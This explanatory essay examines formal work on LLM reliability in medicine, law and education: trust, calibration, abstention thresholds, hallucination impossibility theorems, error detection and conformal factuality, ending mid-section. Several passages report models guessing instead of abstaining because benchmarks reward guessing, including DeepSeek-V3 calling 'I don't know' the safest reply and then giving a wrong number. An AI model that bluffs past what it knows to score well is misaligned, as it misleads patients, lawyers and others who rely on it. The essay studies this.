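# Can a formal theory determine when a language model's answers are trustworthy in medicine, law and education?

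## What it means to trust one answer from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about health, legal matters and schoolwork. Some of the answers are hallucinations, meaning fluent, plausible outputs that are false or unsupported. Researchers in statistics, logic and computer science have tried to work out formally when a person can rely on an output. They have developed some procedures that come with a guarantee, and have also proved that no procedure can work in general.

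A patient asks a language model whether her chest pain can wait until Monday. A lawyer asks for cases that support an argument he is about to file. A teacher pastes in an essay and asks for a grade. Each gets a few confidently worded paragraphs and has to decide what to do with them.

### Four questions inside one word

"Can I trust this?" might mean any of the following:

1. Is this answer correct?
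2. Is the system usually correct on questions of this kind?
3. Is the person justified in relying on it?
4. Do people in fact rely on it?

A system's overall accuracy, the correctness of one answer, and a user's grounds for relying on that answer are separate matters. A research tool can get nine citations in ten right and still give a lawyer the wrong one. A chatbot that told every patient to wait would give some of them correct advice, but none of them would have good grounds for following it.

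*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a system's outputs are justified if it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands anything. This ties justification to the system's record, so it is unclear whether a patient who has never seen that record is justified in trusting an answer. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds that trust requires risk, meaning that the user must stand to lose something. It also holds that trust in an AI system is always trust in a "contract", some behaviour that the user expects from it. The contract can be implicit, but anyone discussing the trust has to state it. For example, a legal tool can fulfil the contract that the cases it cites exist but break the contract that they support the argument.

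*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes, however, that a user's belief in a contract may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the system is. It reserves the term "warranted" for trust that the system's trustworthiness causes. *Trust in AI* (2022) expresses trust in a contract as an evaluator's subjective probability that the model will meet it, given the evidence of the model's behaviour that the evaluator has collected. Two evaluators with different evidence can therefore reach different probabilities. Much of the formal work on reliability is an attempt to replace that subjective probability with a measured one.

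In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants difficult factual questions along with responses from a fictitious model. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but the evidence for this is thin because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. The lawyer's confident paragraphs therefore probably make him more likely to file what they contain, whether it is right or wrong.

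### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

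A language model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

All three were well-formed dates because the rules of grammar and spelling recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them. But a private person's birthday may appear there once or never, and no one can infer it from other birthdays. A sentence with any of the 364 wrong dates is as grammatical as one with the correct date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) bases a theorem on this contrast, about how often models err after their first stage of training.

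Fluency is a weak signal that an answer is correct. Suppose that 99% of a model's correct answers read fluently and 98% of its wrong ones do too. A reader who sees a fluent answer should then multiply the odds that it is correct by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Garbled text would still suggest an error, but current models seldom produce it.

The probability a model assigns to a text is not the probability that the text is true. Asked for the capital of France, a model might assign 0.3 each to "Paris", "It is Paris" and "Paris, France". The correct answer then has a total probability of 0.9, though no single wording has more than 0.3.

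### Ground truth and calibration

Counting errors requires a ground truth, the agreed correct answer to check an output against. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer an automatic check marks as a mismatch may still be valid but missing from the list of accepted answers. If 70 answers in 100 match the key and 6 of the remaining 30 are valid answers that the key omits, the true accuracy is 76%, not 70%.

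The essay poses a worse problem because experienced teachers can disagree about the grade. Suppose two of them give the same grade to 60 of every 100 essays. A program that matched the first teacher on every essay would be 100% accurate by her grades and 60% accurate by her colleague's, and both figures would be correct. Some requests also depend on context that the text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question about phones where the user meant land lines and the answer concerned mobiles. Their definition of error does not account for missing context, and the patient's message about her chest will leave out a lot of it.

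A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. A system that gets only 60 right is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, which they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

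Calibration is useful but easy to overrate. A system that reports 70% confidence in every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme examples. A model that always answers wrongly, and so hallucinates every time, has no calibration error if it always reports 0% confidence. A model that is always right, and so never hallucinates, has the worst possible calibration error if it reports 0% confidence in every answer.

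Calibration also changes during training. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that adjusts a model by rewarding preferred outputs. A confidence score can be informative without being calibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.966 between confidence and error rate across groups of questions for Google's Gemma 3 27B, meaning that higher confidence very consistently went with fewer errors. But a model whose confidence was 20 points too high throughout could show the same correlation.

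### When answering beats abstaining

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person. If a system abstains on 40 questions in 100 and gets 54 of the other 60 right, 90% of its answers are correct, but it has correctly answered only 54% of the questions. Whether that is better than answering everything depends on how much harm an error does.

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let an error cost *L* points. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has an expected score of

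*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Answering is worthwhile only when this exceeds 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The right-hand side is the answering threshold, *t*, so the penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Kalai and colleagues propose stating this penalty in the instructions of every test question, so that a model's output can depend on it. They trace the practice of penalising errors to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The table applies the threshold to an answer that is 80% likely to be correct.

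| Answering threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.0 |

Most tests of language models use the scoring in the top row, where a wrong answer loses no points, so guessing never scores worse than not answering. The results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect of this scoring. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer 63.2%. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and didn't answer 2.6%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each error loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

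Neither model in that comparison was told about penalties, so the test may have been unfair. Kalai and colleagues also ran four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells GPT-5, one of the models that scored below zero.

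In the Gemma study, when the instructions stated no threshold, Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. Under the formula, that threshold corresponds to deducting 0.63 points for an error, which is less than a correct answer earns. When the instructions did state a threshold, Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

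The derivation is trivial and correct, but its inputs are a problem. One is *p*, which nobody observes, so any error in the system's calibration carries over into the decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a system reports 92% confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time. The expected gain appears to be 0.2 points per answer, but the actual result is an average loss of 1.0.

The other input is the harm a response could do. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect this harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the user. It varies even between answers to the same question. Wrongly telling the patient that she can wait might lead to her death, while wrongly sending her to hospital wastes an evening, so the two pieces of advice need different thresholds. Abstaining can also do harm, because the system's caution doesn't protect a patient who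 reads "I don't know" and goes back to bed. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −*L* and an abstention −*b*, the threshold for answering becomes (*L* − *b*)/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 9, raising *b* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide what level of error rules out autonomous use in medicine or law, which seems right, since no theorem determines that level.

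### Averages, groups and single cases

Suppose a vendor promises that at most 5% of a medical chatbot's answers are wrong, and the promise holds: 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Of those 1,000 answers, 900 were to questions about common complaints, with 20 errors, and 100 were to questions from pregnant patients, with 30 errors. The error rate is about 2% for common complaints and 30% for pregnant patients.

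The vendor has given a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all cases but not necessarily for each case or group. A pregnant patient needs a conditional guarantee, which holds within a stated group or kind of case. A model can also do better for some groups than it does on average. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance, but more often right for certain sub-populations. A user who can identify those sub-populations has reason to trust the model there. On this account, people who ask for a model they can trust to be correct want a way to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, which a good average doesn't provide.

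Abstention can make error rates misleading in the same way. A system that receives 1,000 requests, answers 200 and gets 50 of those wrong has an error rate of 5% across all requests and 25% across the answers it gave. Both figures are correct, so a buyer should ask which one the guarantee covers.

Narrowing the group until it contains only the patient at hand creates two problems. First, there are too few cases left to estimate an error rate. 30 errors in 100 cases give a rough estimate, but one error in 4 cases gives almost no information. Second, she belongs to many groups at once, by age, symptom and medical history, each with its own error rate, and none is obviously the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Her answer is either right or wrong, so "90% likely to be correct" always describes a class of answers that somebody chose to put hers in.

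### What "determine" could mean

A formal theory might determine that an answer is trustworthy in three senses, which differ a good deal in strength.

A formal theory might yield a proof about one output. That requires a formal specification, a statement of what counts as correct that is precise enough for a program to check. A calculation has one. The claim that a case exists in the law reports comes close, since a database lookup can settle it. No one has written a specification for whether a patient with chest pain can wait for medical attention.

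A formal theory might yield a bound on an error rate, such as "at most 5% of answers are wrong". Conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a cutoff, gives such bounds. They concern whether the system is usually correct, and they hold only under assumptions about how new requests resemble those in the examples.

A formal theory might instead rank outputs by risk. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to one question, produces such a ranking. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and 8 of those are among the 20 ranked riskiest, a person who checks those 20 removes 8 errors and leaves 2 among the 80 unchecked answers. This saves effort, but the ranking alone doesn't guarantee the same result next time. Where there is no answer key, as with the essay grade, errors can't be counted. A method such as the reliance certificate, a set of stability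 tests, instead assigns a single recommendation to one of four levels of support.

Applying the answering threshold requires the probability that a particular answer is correct. A ranking does not provide that probability, and a bound on the average error rate provides one only for a whole population of requests. A proof that the answer is correct would make the threshold unnecessary, but of the three people, only the lawyer has asked for something that a program could check, even partly.

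## Theorems that say some errors must remain

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always make some errors. Each proof depends on a definition of "error" and on assumptions about the model. If the result held without those conditions, nobody could ever certify a model as error-free, however well it did in tests. Patients and lawyers want to know how often errors occur on questions like theirs, and most of the proofs don't establish that.

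### Writing text and judging it

In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with classifying a given text as valid or as an error. Writing is harder in the sense that any model that writes text can also serve as a classifier, and if it makes many mistakes as a classifier, it must also write many errors. The result is about base models, which have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to imitate a huge body of text.

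Suppose there are |*V*| valid texts and |*E*| plausible errors. The classifier looks up the probability that the model assigns to a text and accepts the text if that probability is above 1/|*E*|. Half of the test items are valid texts, with the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. If the classifier gets a share *c* of the items wrong, then

error rate of the model ≥ 2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

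where *δ* is the gap between the share of the model's own output that the classifier accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts.

The proof is short. Since the test is half valid texts and half errors, 2*c* equals the share of training text that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*| under the model, so the share of errors it accepts is no larger than the model's chance of writing one of them. The shares of training text and model output that it rejects differ by at most *δ*. The rejected output consists of errors, which count towards the model's error rate, and valid texts, which each have a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and so together at most |*V*|/|*E*|. Adding these terms gives the bound.

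A model that has learned what dates look like but nothing about one person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Because 1/365 is below the cutoff of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, which is wrong for all the valid items and right for all the errors, so *c* = 0.5. It accepts none of the model's output and none of the training text, so *δ* = 0. The bound in this case is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, which is almost exactly the model's true error rate of 364/365, or 99.726%.

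Kalai and colleagues treat *δ* as a measure of miscalibration, though a much weaker one than how well stated confidence matches accuracy, because *δ* compares the model with its training text at a single cutoff. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. It lowers a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If 80% of the training text lies above the cutoff but only 70% of the model's output does, then raising the probability of everything above the cutoff would lower the loss, so training isn't finished. The slope of the loss under that adjustment has size *δ*.

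The bound assumes training text without a single error. Real text contains plenty, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates as a result.

Some errors occur because a model is too crude for its task. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model can't favour "her mind" after one and "his mind" after the other. It therefore errs at least half the time across the two prompts. A better model removes this sort of error. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. A better model doesn't help with a birthday that is missing from the training text.

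### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the preprint bases the bound on the singleton rate, which a person could calculate by counting. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of someone's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If we hide one of the 10,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, in which case the other 9,999 contain nothing about that person. The next birthday that comes up therefore has about a 20% chance of belonging to someone the text never mentioned, and any date the model gives for that person is a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

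The 20% is therefore the error rate over all birthday questions, asked in the proportions in which the text mentions people. The errors fall mainly on people whom the text leaves out, rather than on the 2,000 who appear once, whose birthdays a model could memorise. The singleton rate is the share of mentions, not of people, that belong to someone who appears once. If the other 8,000 mentions concern 500 famous people, with 16 mentions each, then 2,000 of the 2,500 people (80%) appear once, but the singleton rate is still 20%. The preprint's introduction is unclear on this point because it refers to 20% of birthday facts, whereas its theorem divides by mentions.

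The formal theorem is also weaker than the rule of thumb. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on *N* mentions is at least

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

For a singleton rate of 20% and *δ* = 0, this gives:

| Mentions in training, *N* | Deduction for sample size | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | no bound |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 7.7% |
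| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.005 | 18.9% |

The theorem is uninformative at 10,000 mentions and becomes informative only at around 330,000. For very large *N*, its bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method reaches an error rate of about 20.0% at a billion mentions with *δ* = 0.

The citation the lawyer requested is like a birthday, because nobody can infer the volume and page number of an obscure case from the legal argument it supports. A base model whose training data lacks the citation therefore has to invent one. Whether chest pain can wait follows from general patterns of disease that recur throughout medical text, so the singleton rate gives no bound for that question. The general bound still applies in principle, but nobody can list the valid and invalid replies to the patient's message.

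### Whether "inevitable" is the right word

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They point out that a system built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else.

The bound allows for such a system when *δ* is large. Suppose the training text gives a person's birthday 90% of the time and calls it unknown 10% of the time. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its classifier accepts all of the model's output and only 10% of the training text, so *δ* is 0.9 and the bound drops just below zero. A model that makes no errors on facts it couldn't have learned must have a large *δ*, which means that it no longer imitates its training text. But a model that gives 1 January as everyone's birthday also has a large *δ*, and it is nearly always wrong.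 Later training can therefore raise *δ* until the bound no longer guarantees errors, even though the model still makes them.

Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the preprint, has since made a stronger claim. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, he calls hallucinations "inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset", and says that until a model has seen every piece of information in the world, it may have to guess. The preprint is more reliable on this point, because a model that can abstain doesn't have to guess, and abstaining breaks the calibration on which his claim depends.

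In both accounts, some errors survive later training because of how models are tested. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit. They propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the instructions. This would be an easy fix if models already responded well to such rubrics.

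### Training a model to abstain

Language models mostly don't abstain when told that errors will be penalized. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, and told them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. On the 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained under any penalty, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, even the model with the lowest error rate would lose an average of about 5 points per question, while a program that always abstained would score zero. Abstention was more common on the science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% without a penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. On one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that the safest reply was "I don't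 know", but then gave a wrong number.

The newer models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, though still too little, so models may be starting to respond to penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that training causes the weak response. The usual training method for questions with checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining, so guessing never lowers a model's reward.

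Their remedy, reinforced hesitation, scores a wrong answer as −*λ* instead, where *λ* is a penalty fixed throughout training. This puts the answering threshold at *λ*/(1 + *λ*). They trained a separate copy of a small open model for each penalty and kept the other training settings the same, so that differences between the copies would come from the penalty.

They did this for logic puzzles, competition mathematics and multiple-choice medical questions. The mathematics model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the medical model has 1.7 billion, so both are tiny by current standards.

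| Penalty *λ* in training | Threshold | Mathematics: answered | Mathematics: correct when answered | Medicine: answered | Medicine: correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | not given |

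The tradeoff looks good in mathematics. With a penalty of 1, the model lost less than one percentage point of correct answers, and its wrong answers fell from 11.4% of all problems to 6.3%. It also abstained on problems it would have been more likely to get wrong. The copy trained without a penalty was correct only 33.6% of the time on the 154 problems that the model usually declined, compared with 88.5% overall.

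The medical results show how many correct answers a model with too little medical knowledge loses when it is trained to be cautious. Given 10,000 questions, the copy trained without a penalty for wrong answers gets about 5,007 right and 4,991 wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 5 answers only 725, getting 631 right and 94 wrong. At a penalty of 10, the model declines nearly everything. This is sensible because answering scores better than declining only above 90.9% accuracy, and none of the medical copies reaches that level even on the questions it answers. A larger model would have more medical knowledge and could answer more often.

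The puzzle results are harder to use because the reported figures conflict. The main text reports that wrong answers fell below 2% for every penalty from 1 upwards, but an appendix caption gives 10–15% for the highest penalties.

Models can therefore be trained to abstain, which supports the preprint's objection to "inevitable". But Mohamadi and colleagues prove nothing about the error rate that a trained model will have on new questions. They state that their threshold describes an ideal, calibrated decision-maker, and that training may not produce one. The medical model's tendency to abstain did carry over to a second exam with much longer questions, where the copy with a penalty of 5 answered 5.6% of the questions and got 85.7% of those right. This result is encouraging, but it was measured on only one other exam.

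The fixed penalty is more of a problem for the patient with chest pain, because a copy trained with *λ* = 5 applies the same threshold to "you can wait" and "go to hospital". Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model using prompts that stated the penalty, which varied from problem to problem. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

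People also don't accept "I don't know" as an answer. In the puzzle experiments, repeating a question up to 64 times until the model answered, as a patient might do with a chatbot, cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. It also raised wrong or unusable answers from 3% to 7%.

### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no change in training can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a computable function that takes in a string of text and always returns another. They treat ground truth as a function too, with exactly one correct output for each input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much it has been trained, its output differs from the truth on at least one input.

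The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models and a list of all the questions. In this small example, the answers are whole numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 7 | **5** |
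| Truth | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Xu and colleagues build the truth by going down the diagonal and adding 1 to each number. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, however long the list is. Further training doesn't help, because the list includes each model once for every stage of its training. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they choose a truth for question *n* that differs from the answers of each of the first *n* models. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and on every question after it.

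The list can contain every program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length of its input. Xu and colleagues place all current language models in that class. The argument is sound and shows that no single program can solve every problem that some program can solve.

Xu and colleagues prove that every model errs on some ground truth, which they construct from the model's own answers. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable for real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't follow. The truth about which cases appear in the law reports existed before the model and doesn't depend on its outputs. It is also finite, so a lookup table can reproduce it without error.

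Their definition also counts any output other than the one correct string as a hallucination, including "I don't know" (unless that is the correct string). The calculator-and-database system that Kalai and colleagues describe never outputs a falsehood, yet by this definition it hallucinates on every question it declines. A reader who takes "hallucination" to mean a fluent falsehood will think the theorem proves more than it does.

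### How infinitely many errors can be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument by proving that there is a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute that truth, since such a program would itself be a model without errors. But they argue that the result has no practical importance, because an infinite set of questions can have an arbitrarily small probability.

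Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many different errors, but those questions have a combined probability of only 1/2²⁰, so a user gets a wrong answer about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that suitable training can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough training data of sufficient quality and some prior knowledge of input lengths. They conclude that when a model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, never the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

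The two results are compatible because they assume different things. Xu and colleagues allow unlimited training but require a correct answer to every input, however rarely anyone asks it. Suzuki and colleagues take into account how often each question is asked and require only that the probability of error be small. Suzuki and colleagues are right on the narrow point that diagonalisation can't explain why a chatbot invents citations.

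Their positive result is less reassuring than its title suggests, because it requires training data that covers nearly everything users are likely to ask. They assume nothing about the structure of language or about the truth, which they count as an advantage. But if the truth can be anything, the correct answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. A patient's 100-word description of her symptoms has probably never occurred before in exactly that form. A model that handles it well generalises from similar descriptions, and a theorem that assumes nothing about the truth can't guarantee that this will work.

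For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate measures how far a real body of text falls short of that coverage. As the text comes to include every fact that people ask about, the rate goes to zero, and so does the lower bound on errors. Anyone with a training set could calculate its singleton rate, which makes the rate more useful than a proof that errors never disappear completely or a proof that unlimited good data would make them rare.

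Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that whether a small probability is negligible also depends on how the model is used. If a health service answers 10 million messages a year and one answer in a million is wrong, it should expect ten wrong answers a year.

### Competing parts inside one model

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats a model's components as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. He proves that when the components contest a fact they all hold, no way of combining their bids can do all four of these things: report the knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the bids support, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best available answer.

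The auction is a doubtful premise. Karpowicz derives the impossibility from a theorem about agents who may misreport private information for their own gain, but the components of a language model have no gains of their own, because training adjusts them all together to lower one loss. He calls this version idealised and adds two others, one about combining probability forecasts and one about the transformer, the design that most language models use. In the transformer version, the excess confidence depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts. Redrawing the divisions changes the excess but not the model's output, so the excess can't measure whether the output is true.

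Karpowicz acknowledges that his theorem doesn't show that any particular output is false, or that every model and every question meets its conditions, and he leaves experiments to others. The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on how often a model errs. His distinction between support and truth is more useful. A program may be able to check that a summary follows from the judgments a lawyer supplied, but the summary can still be wrong about the law if a higher court has reversed one of them.

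### Detecting errors automatically

If some errors remain, a second program, called a detector, might catch them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when such a detector can exist. They represent the truth as a set of statements. The detector has a list of candidate sets, with the true one included but not marked. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and eventually receives every one. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate set, and whether the language model can output that statement. Each time it receives a true statement, it gives a verdict on whether the model ever outputs anything false. It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdict is correct from some point onwards.

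Their illustration uses numbers as statements. The candidates for the set of true statements are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Suppose the true statements are the multiples of 2. A language model that outputs the multiples of 4 never outputs a false statement, since all of them are even. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 hallucinates, because some of them, such as 3, 9 and 15, are odd.

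Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that no detector can succeed for this collection. A detector can succeed by computing the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has received. If the right number is 2 and 12, 20 and 6 arrive, the divisor goes from 12 to 4 to 2. The divisor always settles on the right number, at the latest when that number itself arrives. From then on, the detector has identified the true candidate and can search the model's outputs for anything outside it.

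A different collection does defeat every detector. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and the sets {1, …, *n*} for every *n*, and the language model outputs all whole numbers. We send the detector the number 1 repeatedly. If {1} were the truth, the model would be hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. When it does, we add 2 and keep repeating 1 and 2. If {1, 2} were the truth, the model would still be hallucinating, so the detector must report it again. We then add 3 and continue in the same way. Every whole number eventually arrives, so the truth is the set of all whole numbers and the model never hallucinated. But the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms, so it never settles on the correct answer.

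The main theorem is that, for any collection, a detector that sees only true statements can succeed exactly when some program can identify the truth from those same statements. If such a program exists, the detector can use the same method as for the multiples, identifying the truth and then comparing the model's outputs with it. Conversely, a working detector can be used to identify the truth by running it on each candidate as if that candidate were a language model's output. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement arrives, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains something false. The first candidate that is never ruled out by either check is the truth. Few collections allow identification, and Dana Angluin worked out which ones do in 1980.

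Detection becomes possible for every collection, including the one for which true statements alone were not enough, if the detector also receives labelled errors. In this setting, every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label of true or false, and the detector checks whether the language model outputs any statement labelled false so far. If it does, the detector reports that the model hallucinates. Otherwise, it reports that the model is clean. For example, if the truth is {1, …, 100}, the number 101 eventually arrives with the label "false", and the detector finds that the model outputs it.

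Karbasi and colleagues read this as support for training with expert feedback and as proof that detection requires labelled errors. But detection doesn't require them for collections like the multiples. For other collections, the theorem rules out only a detector that is eventually perfect, so one that catches 80% of errors is still possible without labels. The positive result also has demanding conditions, since the experts must eventually label every false statement and never make a mistake.

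The label "hallucinates" also applies to the model as a whole. A model earns it if even one of a billion possible outputs is false. The lawyer could have assumed that anyway, and he learns nothing from it about the case he is about to cite.

Above all, a user can't know when a detector that succeeds in the limit has reached that limit. After 12 and 20 have arrived, the greatest common divisor is 4, so the detector would flag a model that outputs only even numbers as hallucinating because it outputs 2. When 6 arrives, the divisor falls to 2 and the detector corrects its mistake. But the user can't know that this correction is the last, since a later 9 would lower the divisor to 1. With labelled errors, a verdict of hallucination is final because the detector has found an actual false statement. A clean verdict, which is the one a patient would rely on, always remains provisional.

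Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors reliable detection would take, so a hospital with 2,000 labelled answers can't use their theorem to tell whether it has enough. It needs a guarantee that holds for a finite sample, and such a guarantee has to allow for some errors.

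## Error limits set from labelled examples

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee of this kind. Suppose the hospital accepts that up to 10% of its chatbot's answers will contain a false claim. Conformal prediction uses the labelled answers to work out how much text to delete from each new answer to stay within that limit. It works with any language model, because it deletes more text from a worse model's answers.

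Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction before today's chatbots existed, for programs that predict a label or a number. It returns a set of predictions that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A patient can't use a set of several thousand possible replies, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts the method to return a single reply with the doubtful claims removed.

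### Finding the cutoff

The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A program gives every claim a confidence score.
3. People label the claims in a set of example answers as true or false, and the scores of the false claims determine a cutoff.
4. When a new answer arrives, software deletes every claim that scores at or below the cutoff, and a language model joins the remaining claims into prose.

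Suppose a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th US president, led the country through the Civil War and was born in Idaho. The three claims score 95, 90 and 40. Only the last is false, since he was born in Kentucky, so any cutoff of 40 or more removes every false claim from this answer. An answer's required cutoff is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, which is 40 here, or 0 if it has no false claims.

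With 99 labelled answers and a 10% error level, the cutoff for new answers is the 90th smallest of the labelled answers' required cutoffs. If that is 62, applying it to the labelled answers would remove every false claim from 90 of them and leave at least one false claim in each of the other nine. It would remove the claim about Idaho from the Lincoln answer and keep the rest. It would also remove a true claim with a score of 55.

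Some papers score each claim's risk instead of its confidence. The procedure is otherwise the same, but software deletes the claims above the cutoff, and the count to 90 starts from the largest score.

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that a new answer has a chance of between 90% and 91% of coming out with no false claims. Statisticians call this chance the coverage. For *n* labelled examples and an error level *α*, the cutoff is in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and

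1 − *α* ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

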